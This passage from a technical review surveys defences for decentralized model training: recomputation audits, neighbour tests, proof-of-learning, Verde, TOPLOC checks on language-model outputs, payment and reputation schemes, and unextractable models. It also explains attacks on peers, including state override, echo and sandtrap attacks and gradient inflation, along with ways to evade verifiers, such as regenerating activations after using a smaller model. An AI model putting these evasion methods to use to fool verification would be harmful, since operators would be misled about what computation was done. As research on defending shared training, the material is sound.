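where n is the number of peers, δ the malicious share, m the number of peers checked per step and σ² the noise in the gradients (constants left out). The first term is the ordinary cost of noisy gradients, and the second is the cost of the attack. Halving ε multiplies the first by 16 but the second only by 4. For a sufficiently accurate model, the attack therefore adds almost nothing to the training time, and no error floor remains.

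In the first experiment, 16 peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 7 of them started attacking at step 1,000. With the stronger of two clipping settings, one validator per step was enough for training to recover from five of the six types of attack. The sixth, "A Little Is Enough", required two validators, which took up an eighth of the computing power. Medians and CenteredClip without audits failed against most of the attacks, even on a trusted server.

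The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, which fits the audit formula. With one validator and nine honest peers out of 16, the chance that an honest peer checks a given attacker is about 4% per step, so an attacker has less than a 1% chance of lasting 150 steps. When the attackers cheated only at every tenth step, they lasted longer but did less damage at any one time, and one validator was enough.

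Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. With four validators per step, the honest peers banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with its normal progress after about 150 steps. They tried only two attacks at this scale and ran each once.

Banned attackers can return under new names, so Gorbunov and colleagues put newcomers on probation. The other peers ignore a newcomer's gradients until randomly chosen validators have approved T of them. An attacker gains nothing by splitting one machine's work among several identities. If T = 10 and the machine does half of the work for each of two identities, each identity passes probation with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

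An attacker willing to do the honest work can still earn trust, attack, get banned and start again. The researchers suggest making probation long enough for training to recover between attacks, but they offer this as a heuristic, without proof.

The bigger restriction is that everyone must hold the data. One of the six attacks in the experiments was training on wrong labels, and validators could catch it because they had the right ones. Hospitals could not audit each other this way without sharing patient records. Even if a hospital shared records with wrong labels, a validator who repeated the calculation on them would get the same gradient and hash, so the check would confirm that the hospital did the prescribed computation but would not detect the wrong labels.

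### A statistical test of neighbours

In Zhang and colleagues' method, each peer keeps its own data and nobody recomputes anything. Peers first train with an existing robust method until their models nearly agree. They then run a test once, and each peer cuts off the neighbours that fail it. The remaining network trains without clipping or trimming.

For the test, each peer sets aside some examples, splits them at random into two halves and computes a gradient on each half. It sends both gradients to its neighbours. A receiving peer i forms a robust average ĝ_i of its neighbours' first gradients, and gives each neighbour j the score

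S_ij = (g_j⁽¹⁾ − ĝ_i) · (g_j⁽²⁾ − ĝ_i)

where g_j⁽¹⁾ and g_j⁽²⁾ are neighbour j's two gradients and the dot is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. (The full version can also rescale the differences or project them onto fewer dimensions.)

If j is honest, both differences are mostly noise from separate examples, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A malicious neighbour's two gradients deviate in the same direction, which gives a large positive score.

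The peer still has to choose a threshold r above which a score counts as too large. Honest scores are roughly symmetric around zero, so the peer can estimate how many honest neighbours score above r by counting the scores below −r. It chooses the lowest r at which this estimate is at most a fraction α of the number of all scores above r.

For example, suppose six honest neighbours score −4, −2.5, −1, 1, 2 and 3, four malicious ones score 20, 25, 30 and 40, and α = 0.2. Just above r = 2.5, one score lies below −r and five lie above r, so the ratio is 1/5, the highest that α allows. The peer cuts all four attackers and also the honest neighbour that scored 3. Without the attackers, the threshold would be 4 and the peer would cut nobody.

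A peer may cut off a neighbour that still accepts messages from it, so influence becomes uneven, as it did for the middle peer in the line of three. To correct for this, each peer divides its gradient step by a running estimate of its own influence on the network.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every honest peer cuts its links to all its malicious neighbours while the honest peers stay connected to each other. When this happens, the average squared length of the gradient over K rounds falls to the order of 1/√(Km), where m is the number of honest peers, the same order as in ordinary decentralized training without attackers. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this value, which continues towards zero as K grows.

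The proof assumes that all honest peers draw their data from the same distribution, since a peer with unusual data would, like an attacker, deviate in the same direction twice. It also assumes that the attackers' gradients differ from the honest ones by more than the noise, that the honest peers have enough links among themselves to tolerate some mistaken cuts, and that the first phase brings their models close together.

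In the experiments, 150 peers trained a small neural network on MNIST. Of these, 20% were malicious, and each pair of peers was linked with probability one half. All the honest peers found all their malicious neighbours under three attacks, starting from three robust methods. Accuracy was 96.9% to 97.6%, while the robust methods alone ranged from 10.9% to 97.3% on the honest peers. The best of them, BALANCE, was within 0.1 percentage points of the new method under two attacks and about 11 points behind under the third.

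Between 3.6% and 39.9% of the neighbours that honest peers cut off were also honest. These mistakes did little harm here because each peer had about 75 neighbours with much the same data. Cutting off honest peers would do more harm in a sparse network, or in one where a single hospital has all the cases of a rare disease.

Missing an attacker was much worse. With 10% of the peers malicious, one version of the method had a detection rate of 99.9% under inner product manipulation, but its accuracy was only 78.8%. Over five runs with 135 honest peers each, that rate means about one peer kept a malicious neighbour in one run. The peers use plain averaging after the test, so one undetected attacker can ruin the model.

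An attacker could exploit this by behaving well until the test is over. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeating the test would deal with attackers that change their behaviour, and whether the test can be adapted to honest peers whose data differ.

### Proof-of-learning and its slack

Another weakness of Gorbunov and colleagues' audits is that they compare hashes, so two honest machines must get exactly the same result. Computers round after every operation, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so a validator with a different processor could accuse an honest peer, and the others would then ban one of the two. The 16-machine test with ALBERT-large didn't test for this problem, because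 every machine had the same type of processor.

One remedy is to accept small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) does this in a scheme that lets a trainer show that a model came from real training. The trainer saves a copy of the model every k steps and records which examples it used in each step, along with their hashes. For each epoch (one pass through the data), a trusted verifier picks the Q largest changes between one saved copy and the next, repeats the training steps behind them, and accepts if its results are within a distance δ of the saved ones. The verifier has to calibrate δ for the hardware, the model and the data.

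Suppose an epoch has 1,000 steps, and the trainer saves a copy of the model every 100. Checking the largest change in each epoch takes the verifier 10% of the original computation, and the trainer must store ten copies per epoch. Checking more often or saving more copies makes the test stricter but requires more computation or storage.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes because honest training tends to move in small steps, while a forger who invents a history for someone else's model may have to make a big jump somewhere. They argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training.

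Later researchers found otherwise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two papers describing false proofs that take little computation to produce, and lists resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved problems. The selection rule is an obvious target because a forger knows in advance that the verifier will check the largest changes, and can keep the invented ones small. Random audits don't let attackers know in advance which changes will be checked.

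### Verde: finding the first disagreement

The other remedy is to make all machines round in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a referee who does very little work. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which builds systems for decentralized machine learning. A client gives the same training job to two or more trainers and accepts their results if they match. If they don't, a referee, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong. The client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be.

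The referee looks for the first step at which the trainers disagree. Suppose two trainers have run 8,000 steps and their models differ from step 5,321 onwards. They send the referee hashes of their models at every 400th step, which match at step 5,200 but not at step 5,600. The trainers then rerun that stretch and send hashes for every 20th step, which places the first disagreement between steps 5,320 and 5,340. One more round identifies step 5,321. With 20 saved copies per round, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the training.

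A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. In the second phase, the trainers send hashes describing each operation with its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation for which the hashes differ. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks their versions against the client's model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against hashes they have already committed to. The referee recomputes the operation only if the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output. Recomputing that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

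Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of common operations that fixes the order of additions wherever it affects the result, so that honest trainers get identical results. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, RepOps increased training time by 67% on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and by 374% on the smaller and older T4. Two trainers using A100s would therefore need about 3.3 times the total computing time of ordinary training, not counting any disputes.

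The alternative with the strongest guarantee is a cryptographic proof, a short mathematical certificate that anyone can check quickly. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation it certifies. Proving one training step of a network with 125 million parameters took about 15 minutes.

As published, RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per trainer. Large language models usually train across many processors, often with shorter numbers, so Verde isn't yet ready to check such runs. It also fails if all the trainers collude, because the referee steps in only when their results differ. Arun and colleagues note that trainers who share a data centre might also suffer the same fault, and that honest trainers need payment for taking part in disputes.

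### TOPLOC: checking a model's outputs

Some peers contribute text instead of gradients. In the open training run INTELLECT-2, for instance, peers generated answers for the model to learn from. A lazy peer could produce these with a smaller model or less precise arithmetic. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed *TOPLOC*, mostly at the company Prime Intellect, to check which model and prompt a peer used.

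As a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), its last hidden layer outputs several thousand numbers, called activations. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest activations and their positions. Large values vary less between machines than small ones because rounding affects them less. The peer finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

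A verifier runs the prescribed model on the finished text. This is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The verifier compares its own 128 largest activations with those in the proof. It rejects the text if more than 38 of them differ in their binary exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

Ong and colleagues tested this on two types of graphics processor and several implementations of the same calculations. In the worst honest case, 28 of the 128 values failed to match. When they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 failed, even when the instruction was only a few words telling the model to praise tacos. Swapping the model produced more mismatches still. The thresholds separated all the honest cases from all the dishonest ones, but they chose those thresholds after seeing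 error statistics from the same tests. New hardware or unusual prompts could narrow the gap, and a user might search for prompts that make an honest peer fail.

A peer can also pass the check without doing the prescribed work, by generating the text with a small model and then running the large model over the finished text once to get the right activations. TOPLOC cannot detect this because it doesn't check how the peer chose each token. Slight changes to a model's parameters are also hard to detect, so in a run where the model changes a little every round, a peer might use an outdated copy without being caught.

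## The view that honest work should be made the best-paid choice

The case for payments starts from the fact that few people gain anything from ruining a shared model, but everyone who helps to train one can save time, electricity or data by doing less. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that ordinary federated learning has equilibria in which most rational participants contribute nothing.

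On this view, a self-interested peer would work honestly even when unwatched if honest work paid best. Filters and audits don't remove a peer's reason to cheat, and they miss some kinds of cheating. A free rider can skip training and send back the average of the models it has just received. That average is in the middle of its neighbours' models, so clipping and trimming barely change it. An audit can reveal that a peer skipped a calculation, but not that a hospital labelled 200 scans when it could have labelled 2,000. A peer that inflates its gradients still has a reason to do so after its neighbours start clipping, and only has to keep them under the limit.

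This is an argument about motives and not a count of real participants, and it leaves out saboteurs.

### Why everybody shirks

Huynh, Tran Vinh and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, describe free riding as a game between two neighbours. Each can train, at a cost c, or shirk. Both enjoy the improvement in the model whoever did the work, because gossip averaging passes it on. Suppose the improvement is worth 2 to each of them if one trains and 4 if both do, and that c = 3. One peer's payoff is then:

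| | The other peer trains | The other peer shirks |
|---|---|---|
| It trains | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| It shirks | 2 | 0 |

Each peer gets 1 more by shirking, whatever the other does, so both shirk and get 0, although each would get 1 if both trained. Economists call this a public-goods game. This problem arises only because the cost of training (3) lies between what a peer's training is worth to itself (2) and what it is worth to the pair (4). If training cost 1, both would train without encouragement.

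Bornstein and colleagues work out how much data a peer would contribute if it could choose any amount. In their model, a peer that uses m examples has a total loss of

K/M + c·m

where M is the number of examples that all peers use together, c is now the cost of one example, and K is a constant that depends on how noisy the gradients are. A peer training alone does best with √(K/c) examples. In a group, it does best to subtract everyone else's examples from that number and supply only the remainder, if there is any.

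With K = 10,000 and c = 1, a lone peer uses 100 examples. If the others supply 60, it adds 40, and if they supply 100 or more, it adds nothing. Sixteen such peers would therefore use 100 examples in total, the same number as a lone peer, although the best total for the group would be 400.

### Why inflating a gradient pays

Chen and Wang study the opposite problem, in which a peer exaggerates its gradients, as the peer in the earlier example did by doubling them. In their model, a peer may multiply its gradients by any factor a of 1 or more, and may add random noise that averages to zero.

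When N peers estimate a mean, a peer that always inflates by a factor a ends up with a squared error on its own data of

(N / (a + N − 1))²

times what it would have been under honesty. In a group of 100, doubling the gradients reduces this error by only 2%, but multiplying them by 100 reduces it by about 75%. More inflation always helps the inflating peer, and always moves the shared model further from the true average. A payment has to make up for that gain.

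### A payment that two neighbours can calculate

Gossiping neighbours already hold each other's recent models, and Chen and Wang build their payment from these. After each round t, both neighbours calculate the following for each of the two peers:

Δ = ‖θ_{t+1} − 2θ_t + θ_{t−1}‖²

Here θ_t is the peer's model at round t. The peer with the larger Δ pays the other peer C_t times the difference between their Δ values, where C_t is a payment rate fixed in advance.

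Δ measures how much a model's movement changes from one round to the next. It is zero if the model moves by the same amount in the same direction in both rounds. Suppose one peer's model is a single number that goes from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.5, while its neighbour's goes from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.3. The first peer has Δ = (2.5 − 4.2 + 2.0)² = 0.09 and its neighbour has 0.01. If C_t is 10, the first peer pays 0.8 coins.

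Manipulation is easier to tell apart from honest training in Δ than in the squared distance a model moves in one round, although charging for the distance would be simpler. With a step size of λ, manipulation adds an amount of order λ² to both measures. Ordinary progress towards the optimum also adds an amount of order λ² to the squared distance, but only of order λ⁴ to Δ.

This arrangement needs no server to calculate the payments, because both neighbours hold the same numbers and can check each other's result. A peer can't report one thing to the payment system and another to the training algorithm, because both use the models it sends. The payments also balance, since each peer's payment goes to its neighbour. By contrast, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves schemes usually leave a surplus, which nobody could hold without a server.

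### What Chen and Wang prove

The payment rate C_t has to rise over time. Step sizes shrink as training goes on, so the same inflated gradient causes a smaller jump, and at a constant rate cheating late would cost a peer little. Chen and Wang set C_t so that any distortion that is still profitable is at most δ/(t+1)^r on average in round t, where the designer chooses the tolerance δ and r is around one half.

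Small distortions can therefore still bring in a little. If the step size shrinks as 1/(t+1)^v, the gain available in round t shrinks roughly as 1/(t+1)^(v+r). Chen and Wang require v + r to be greater than 1, which makes these gains add up to a finite total even if training never ends. This total is the ε in their guarantee of ε-incentive compatibility, and it is of the order of

L·δ·(v + r)/(v + r − 1)

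where L measures how strongly a peer's reward responds to changes in the model. In one of their tests v = 0.55 and r = 0.51, which makes the last factor about 18. In comparable schemes for federated learning, which rely on a server, the possible gain grows without limit as training continues.

Halving δ halves ε but doubles the payment rate. Chen and Wang acknowledge that higher payments may make participation uneconomic for some peers, so strengthening the guarantee of honesty can violate individual rationality.

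Training still reaches the best model for the group, without an error floor, because profitable distortions shrink towards zero. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance from the best model falls at least as fast as 1/T^v over T rounds, up to constant factors. For other convex losses, the average excess loss falls as 1/T^(1−v). With v = 0.55, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 66 times as many rounds for strongly convex losses and about 167 times as many for other convex losses.

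The proofs assume a connected network with symmetric weights, smooth losses, and gradients that are correct on average and not too noisy. They don't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They also cover only one peer's incentive to cheat while all the others are honest, and assume that a peer pays what it owes.

C_t is harder to calculate than Δ. Its formula includes the most sensitive reward function of any peer, the smallest number of neighbours any peer has, and a measure of how well connected the network is. No peer can observe these alone, so somebody has to estimate them and set the rate for everyone before training starts.

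### How the payments did in tests

Chen and Wang tested the scheme on five peers in a ring, two of which manipulated their gradients. The peers trained one neural network to recognize handwritten characters and another to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Without payments, the two manipulators gained more by inflating their gradients further or adding more noise. With a high enough payment rate, honesty was their best option. Manipulation lowered the models' accuracy, and the payments restored some of it.

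The results are encouraging because the tests included neural networks and two simultaneous cheats, which the proofs don't cover. But the tests used only five peers, and their payment rate followed a different formula that rises much more slowly over the rounds than the one in the proofs.

The scheme is less convincing against shirking. Chen and Wang argue that a peer gains nothing by skipping its gradient. Its model still moves when it mixes with its neighbours' models, so its Δ isn't reliably smaller, and its own data lose their influence on the result. However, their definition of utility leaves out the cost of training. In a group of 1,000 peers, one peer's data hardly affect the final model, but that peer still pays for all the electricity its training uses. Chen and Wang also concede that a saboteur might collect payments by always using very small gradients. A lazy peer could presumably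 do the same.

### FACT: a contest run by a server

Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT to stop peers from shirking, and it relies on a server. Each peer reports its cost per example. The server calculates how many examples a peer with that cost would use if it trained alone, then sets a penalty that makes using that many the peer's best choice in the group too.

A peer could get around this by overstating its cost. In the example with K = 10,000, reporting a cost of 4 instead of 1 lowers the expected contribution from 100 examples to 50. The server therefore also charges fees and uses the money to fund a contest. It sorts the peers into random groups of three and gives a prize to the peer in each group with the middle reported cost. It sets the fees so that a loser is no worse off than if it had trained alone.

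Suppose 15 peers each put 10 coins into the prize fund. Each of the five winners receives three fifteenths of what the other 14 peers paid, or 28 coins. The winners receive 140 coins in total, and the remaining 10 stay with the server.

If a peer doesn't know the others' costs, it may as well assume that its own is the median. Reporting the truth then gives it the best chance of winning by landing in the middle. But a peer that knows its cost is higher than 90% of the others' has only an 18% chance of winning if it is honest, and a 50% chance if it reports the median. A small hospital that finds it difficult to collect data, an example from Bornstein and colleagues, probably knows that its costs are above average.

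Their test of honesty is inconclusive because they drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each peer's own true cost. This put every peer's true cost at the median, so honesty was bound to do well.

In experiments with 16 peers, FACT reduced the average loss to as little as a third of what it was when each peer trained alone on CIFAR-10, and as little as a quarter on MNIST. When ten devices standing in for hospitals trained a model to diagnose skin cancer, FACT reduced the loss by about 66%. The loss in these figures includes the cost of data.

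Training alone is an easy standard to beat, though. In the earlier example, FACT would have each of the 16 peers use 100 examples. The total of 1,600 produces a much better model than the 100 examples that free riders would supply between them, but the cost of the extra data cancels the gain. The average loss, including data costs but before any fees, is 106.25 in both cases. It would be 200 if the peers trained alone and 50 if each used 25 examples, the best number for the group.

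The two schemes differ in what they ask of a server:

| | FACT | Chen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| What might a peer lie about? | Its cost per example | Its gradient |
| Who collects the payments? | The server | The neighbour who is owed |
| Do the payments balance? | No, the server keeps a surplus | Yes |
| Who verifies the inputs? | Nobody verifies the costs, and the server must know how much data each peer used | Both neighbours, from models they already hold |
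| What is the promise? | Honesty is best whatever the others do, if costs are private | Honesty is within ε of the best, if the others are honest |

Chen and Wang's guarantee is weaker because neighbours base payments only on what they can see, while a distorted gradient affects the whole network.

### iDML: the learner pays

A peer may have no use for the model. In *iDML*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider devices that meet by chance and help each other train. The device that wants a better model, called the learner, pays the neighbour that helps it. A smart contract replaces the server. It is a program that moves money according to rules everyone can read, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers.

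1. The neighbour and several validators have already left deposits with the contract. The learner pays in an agreed reward, and the neighbour checks that it has arrived.
2. The two devices train, and each sends the contract a hash of the result.
3. The validators compare the learner's old and new models on test data and vote on whether the help was useful.
4. If most of them approve, the neighbour and the validators share the reward. If most of them reject the work, the learner gets its money back and the neighbour loses the same amount from its deposit. Validators who voted with the minority also pay a penalty.

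A neighbour that cheats loses money on average if the validators reject its work at least half the time.

In a simulation with 50 devices, ten attackers trained on images with wrong labels. Accuracy stopped improving at first, then recovered once the attackers' deposits fell below the minimum for taking part.

A lazy neighbour could exploit the voting rule. Validators approve any model that is at most slightly less accurate than the old one, because late in training even honest help may not raise accuracy. A neighbour asked to train the learner's model and return it could therefore return it unchanged, pass the test and earn the reward.

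Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study the general problem that when rewards depend on a score, a participant may be able to raise its score without improving the model in use. According to their analysis, weak penalties leave such gaming profitable, while excessive ones also discourage useful cooperation. Their remedies include adding private tests to the public ones and choosing carefully whom to audit, but the remedies assume a server that does both.

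### Reputation among neighbours

Huynh and colleagues asked whether reputation could keep peers cooperating. They simulated 2,500 peers on a square grid, each with four neighbours. At the start, half shared their updates and half withheld them. From time to time, each peer compared its payoff with a random neighbour's and might copy that neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying was 50% if both had earned the same and 82% if the neighbour had earned 5 more. This is called an evolutionary game because successful strategies spread without any peer having to work out the best one.

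Without reputation, the share of cooperating peers fell below 5%. Sharing updates was worthwhile early on, when it improved the models a lot. As the models approached their final accuracy, the benefit shrank, but sharing still took the same resources. Peers that kept their updates to themselves therefore earned more, and their neighbours did the same.

In the version with reputation, each peer starts with a score of 1, which rises by 0.1 when the peer shares and falls by 0.1 when it doesn't, but always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The peer's gains are multiplied by this score, and its losses are divided by the score. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, and average accuracy was about 82%, compared with about 70% without reputation.

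The simulation assumes a value for a good reputation and adds it to the payoffs. It shows that cooperation spreads if reputation is worth this much, but a real network would have to provide the benefit, for example by giving reputable peers better models. It would also need reliable records of who shared what. Because newcomers start with a score of 1, a peer whose score has fallen to 0.5 would gain by returning under a new name.

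### DeRelayL: paying with the model

In *DeRelayL*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding contributors with the model itself. Participants train it one after another, and only those who contribute receive a copy.

1. The current owner of a model and the next trainer each put down a deposit, and the owner hands over the model.
2. The trainer improves the model, encrypts it and publishes a hash of the encrypted version, which fixes the model from then on.
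3. Only then does another participant publish the test data, so the trainer can't train on them.
4. Other participants check the results and rank the models. The trainers of the best models, and the owners who supplied them, get their deposits back. Owners also earn coins whenever others successfully build on their models.

A trainer's deposit must exceed what the model is worth to the trainer, because a trainer who takes the model and disappears has in effect bought it for the price of the deposit. But honest trainers can lose their deposits too. Duan and colleagues return deposits only for the top-ranked models, because a lazy trainer could add a little noise to the old model and submit it as new. In their simulation, half of the models rank high enough, so an honest trainer who deposits 10 coins would lose 5 coins per round on average, which later rewards have to make up.

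The simulation had 256 participants, none of whom cheated, so it couldn't show whether the deposits deter cheating. Duan and colleagues note that the participants' coin holdings grew faster and faster, and take this as a sign that the system can sustain itself. However, the system creates these coins itself, and they have value only if someone will trade something for them.

Another obstacle is that checking models is slow. To test a model without seeing it, participants use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Duan and colleagues note that such calculation is more than 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation.

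### Excludability

A trainer in DeRelayL that has the model can give copies to anyone, and the model stops working as a reward once people can get it without contributing. Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can keep people who haven't paid from using it. With ordinary gossip averaging, the model isn't excludable, because every peer gets a copy whatever it did. Any payment has to come from somewhere else, such as a sponsor, a learner that buys help, or buyers of newly issued coins.

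*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes to make the model excludable, so that people need credentials to use it. Contributors would earn these credentials in proportion to the computation they supplied, and the model would run only on the participants' network. If anyone could extract a full copy, they could run it more cheaply in a single data centre, and the credentials would lose their value.

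In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) offer a way to prevent this. They divide the model's layers into stages, as in pipeline parallelism, and no participant holds more than a small part of the model at once. An attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage, so the network keeps changing the stages in ways that cancel out.

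For example, suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 0.5, so that together they multiply by 3. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages are now 12 and 0.25, and together they still multiply by 3. Next time the random number is 5, and the stages become 60 and 0.05. An attacker who copied the first stage when it was 12 and the second when it was 0.05 has a model that multiplies by 0.6 instead of 3.

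In a real model, the random number is a large random matrix T. Participants apply T to one stage and its inverse to the next, then discard T. To repair a mismatch, an attacker would need the product of all the matrices the network used between the two thefts.

Long and colleagues give approximate formulas for the chance that an attacker collects a working copy of the model. Suppose there are 8 stages with 10 copies of each, and the attacker controls 0.1% of the machines. Over 10,000 time steps, it would almost certainly collect all the stages of an unprotected model. If each stage depends on the random changes at both of its boundaries, as in transformers, the attacker's chance of getting compatible stages is about 1 in 150 million. That chance rises to about two in three if the attacker controls 1% of the machines, so the protection depends heavily on keeping any one group's share small.

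In tests on two language models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 changes barely affected the quality of the predictions. With a change every 30 seconds, training took 1.6% longer, and the finished model took 3% longer to respond.

An attacker can also join mismatched stages and retrain the result. Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. *Protocol Learning* set a stricter standard, that extracting a model should cost more than training a new one. Still, a small group could not afford 60% of the cost of training a very large model, so this may be enough to protect the model's commercial value.

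This solution suits people who want to earn money from a model or use it through a network, but not hospitals that want to run a diagnostic model on their own machines.

### Costs, collusion and coins

To set a payment, a designer needs to know roughly what honest work costs. In the game with two neighbours, training costs 3, and any bonus above 1 makes training the better choice. If training costs some peers 3.8, they need a bonus of more than 1.8, and offering this to everyone overpays the rest. If training costs a peer more than 4, the work is worth less to the pair than it costs, but a very generous bonus would still pay for it.

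The schemes also assume that participants act separately. If one company owns two neighbouring peers, any payment between them under Chen and Wang's scheme stays within the company. Yu and colleagues found that three votes per encounter were enough in iDML, but two colluding validators out of three could approve anything. Bornstein and colleagues explicitly assume no collusion and leave the problem to future work.

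Finally, the payment has to be worth more to participants than the trouble of collecting it. In iDML, learners buy their tokens with other digital currency, so somebody has given up something of value for each one. But the contract's fees were about $10 per encounter on the Ethereum blockchain at January 2023 prices, which is a lot for a short training session on a phone. On Polygon, a cheaper blockchain, they were less than 3 cents.

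## The view that some trusted party is still needed

Most of the defences so far still need somebody whom all the peers trust to do a few tasks. Somebody has to estimate how many attackers a peer may face, set Chen and Wang's payment rate, and stop one company from joining under many names. Sceptics conclude that keeping a trusted party would be safer. Their best technical argument is that a server not only averages updates but also stands between the participants and limits what each can do to the others.

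### What an attacker gains without a server

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) compares learning with and without a central server. It focuses mainly on privacy, but the attacker capabilities it describes are just as useful for sabotage.

| | With a server | Peer to peer |
|---|---|---|
| What can one participant send? | One update per round, which affects everyone alike | A different update to each neighbour |
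| What does it see? | Only the combined model | Each neighbour's own update |
| How much can it influence an average? | 1/n, with n participants | 1/m, if its neighbour averages m models |

The last row assumes that whoever averages the updates caps the size of each one. If 1,000 peers each average their own model with those of four neighbours, m is 5, and an attacker has 200 times as much influence on a neighbour as it would have through a server.

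Together, these powers allow what Pasquini and colleagues call a state-override attack. Suppose an attacker has a link to each of the three peers in the line holding 1, 2 and 3, and every peer takes a plain average of its own number and those it receives. To make them all hold 10, the attacker waits for their messages, then sends 27 to the first peer, 34 to the middle one and 25 to the last. The first peer computes (1 + 2 + 27) / 3 = 10, and the other two also get 10. With a server, the attacker would have to choose one number for everyone without seeing the others' numbers.

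The attacker has to hear from all of a victim's neighbours before it sends its own message. If all peers have to send at the same time, the attacker can use the previous round's messages instead, with comparable results.

Seeing individual updates also lets a peer spy on its neighbours. In a sparse network, each peer's model depends mostly on its own data and its neighbours' data until the models agree. In a line of five peers, an update from one end has a weight of only 1/54 when it reaches the other end. In Pasquini and colleagues' echo attack, the attacker estimates what the victim's own data contributed to its model and sends that back. The victim's model then memorizes those data, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was among them. In a test with 36 peers, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data was about ten times as large for the victim as for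 the other peers. Clipping makes spying easier, because a peer that clips its neighbours' models relies more on its own.

Peers could hide their updates with secure aggregation, which reveals only sums, but an attacker with two accounts can get around it. If one account receives the sum of three peers' updates and the other receives the sum of two of them, subtraction reveals the third peer's update. Limiting which peers may connect to each other would also help. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this is hard to enforce without a coordinator who knows the whole network, and a dishonest coordinator could give itself a link to everyone.

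A dishonest server is at least as dangerous as a dishonest peer, since it can replace every participant's model in a single round. But participants only have to worry about one server, whereas any peer with enough links can gain much the same power.

### One attacker against eight honest peers

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, tried the override attack on ClippedGossip. Eight honest peers and one attacker trained on MNIST for 300 epochs, with the digits divided unevenly among the peers. The peers were arranged either in a torus or in a dumbbell, where a single peer connects two groups. The attacker could read every message but not the training data.

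Clipping prevents an instant takeover, so the attacker repeated the override every round and turned every honest peer's model into a list of zeros within 150 epochs. The attack lowered accuracy from between 63% and 87%, depending on the network and the clipping radius, to 9.8% in every setting, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

A second attack, the sandtrap, isolates one peer. In the line of three, the attacker could send 4 to the peer holding 3. That peer would average 2, 3 and 4, get 3 again, and learn nothing from its honest neighbour. A 4 is also much harder to notice than a 98. In the tests, the isolated peer's accuracy fell to between 9% and 24%. The other peers reached 35% to 62%, and did worst in the dumbbell, where the isolated peer was the bridge between the groups.

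Clipping with the theoretically ideal radius, which no real peer can compute, made the override faster. That radius grows with the distances between honest models, which the attack increases. Early in training, the radius was up to 1,000 times its normal size.

Raynal and colleagues say that their networks meet the assumptions of the convergence theorem for ClippedGossip. But the attacker had about a quarter or a fifth of its neighbours' mixing weight. That is probably more than the theorem allows, as in He and colleagues' own tests, so the attack doesn't necessarily contradict the proof. Raynal and colleagues' tests also predate CS+, so they don't show how well that rule would resist the attack.

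Raynal and colleagues claim that decentralized learning always provides less robustness than federated learning, but their tests support a weaker claim. With plain averaging and every peer linked to every other, a mild attack did more damage than it did through a server, because the attacker could send each peer a different message. With ClippedGossip or the geometric median, the fully connected network and the server performed almost equally, though peers in a ring still failed.

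On this evidence, peers can match an honest server if every peer exchanges messages with every other, but this takes far more messages. A thousand peers would send 999,000 per round, compared with 2,000 through a server. The evidence also covers only gossip-style averaging. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that the more important difference is between averaging separately trained models and solving one optimization problem jointly, and call for more work on the joint approach.

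### A small set of trusted data

A trusted party could also help by supplying a reference for judging updates. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2021, the server collects a small set of clean examples and computes its own update from them every round. It then treats the participants' updates as follows:

1. It gives each update a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and its own. The weight is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Updates that point backwards also get 0.
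2. It rescales every update to the length of its own.
3. It takes the weighted average.

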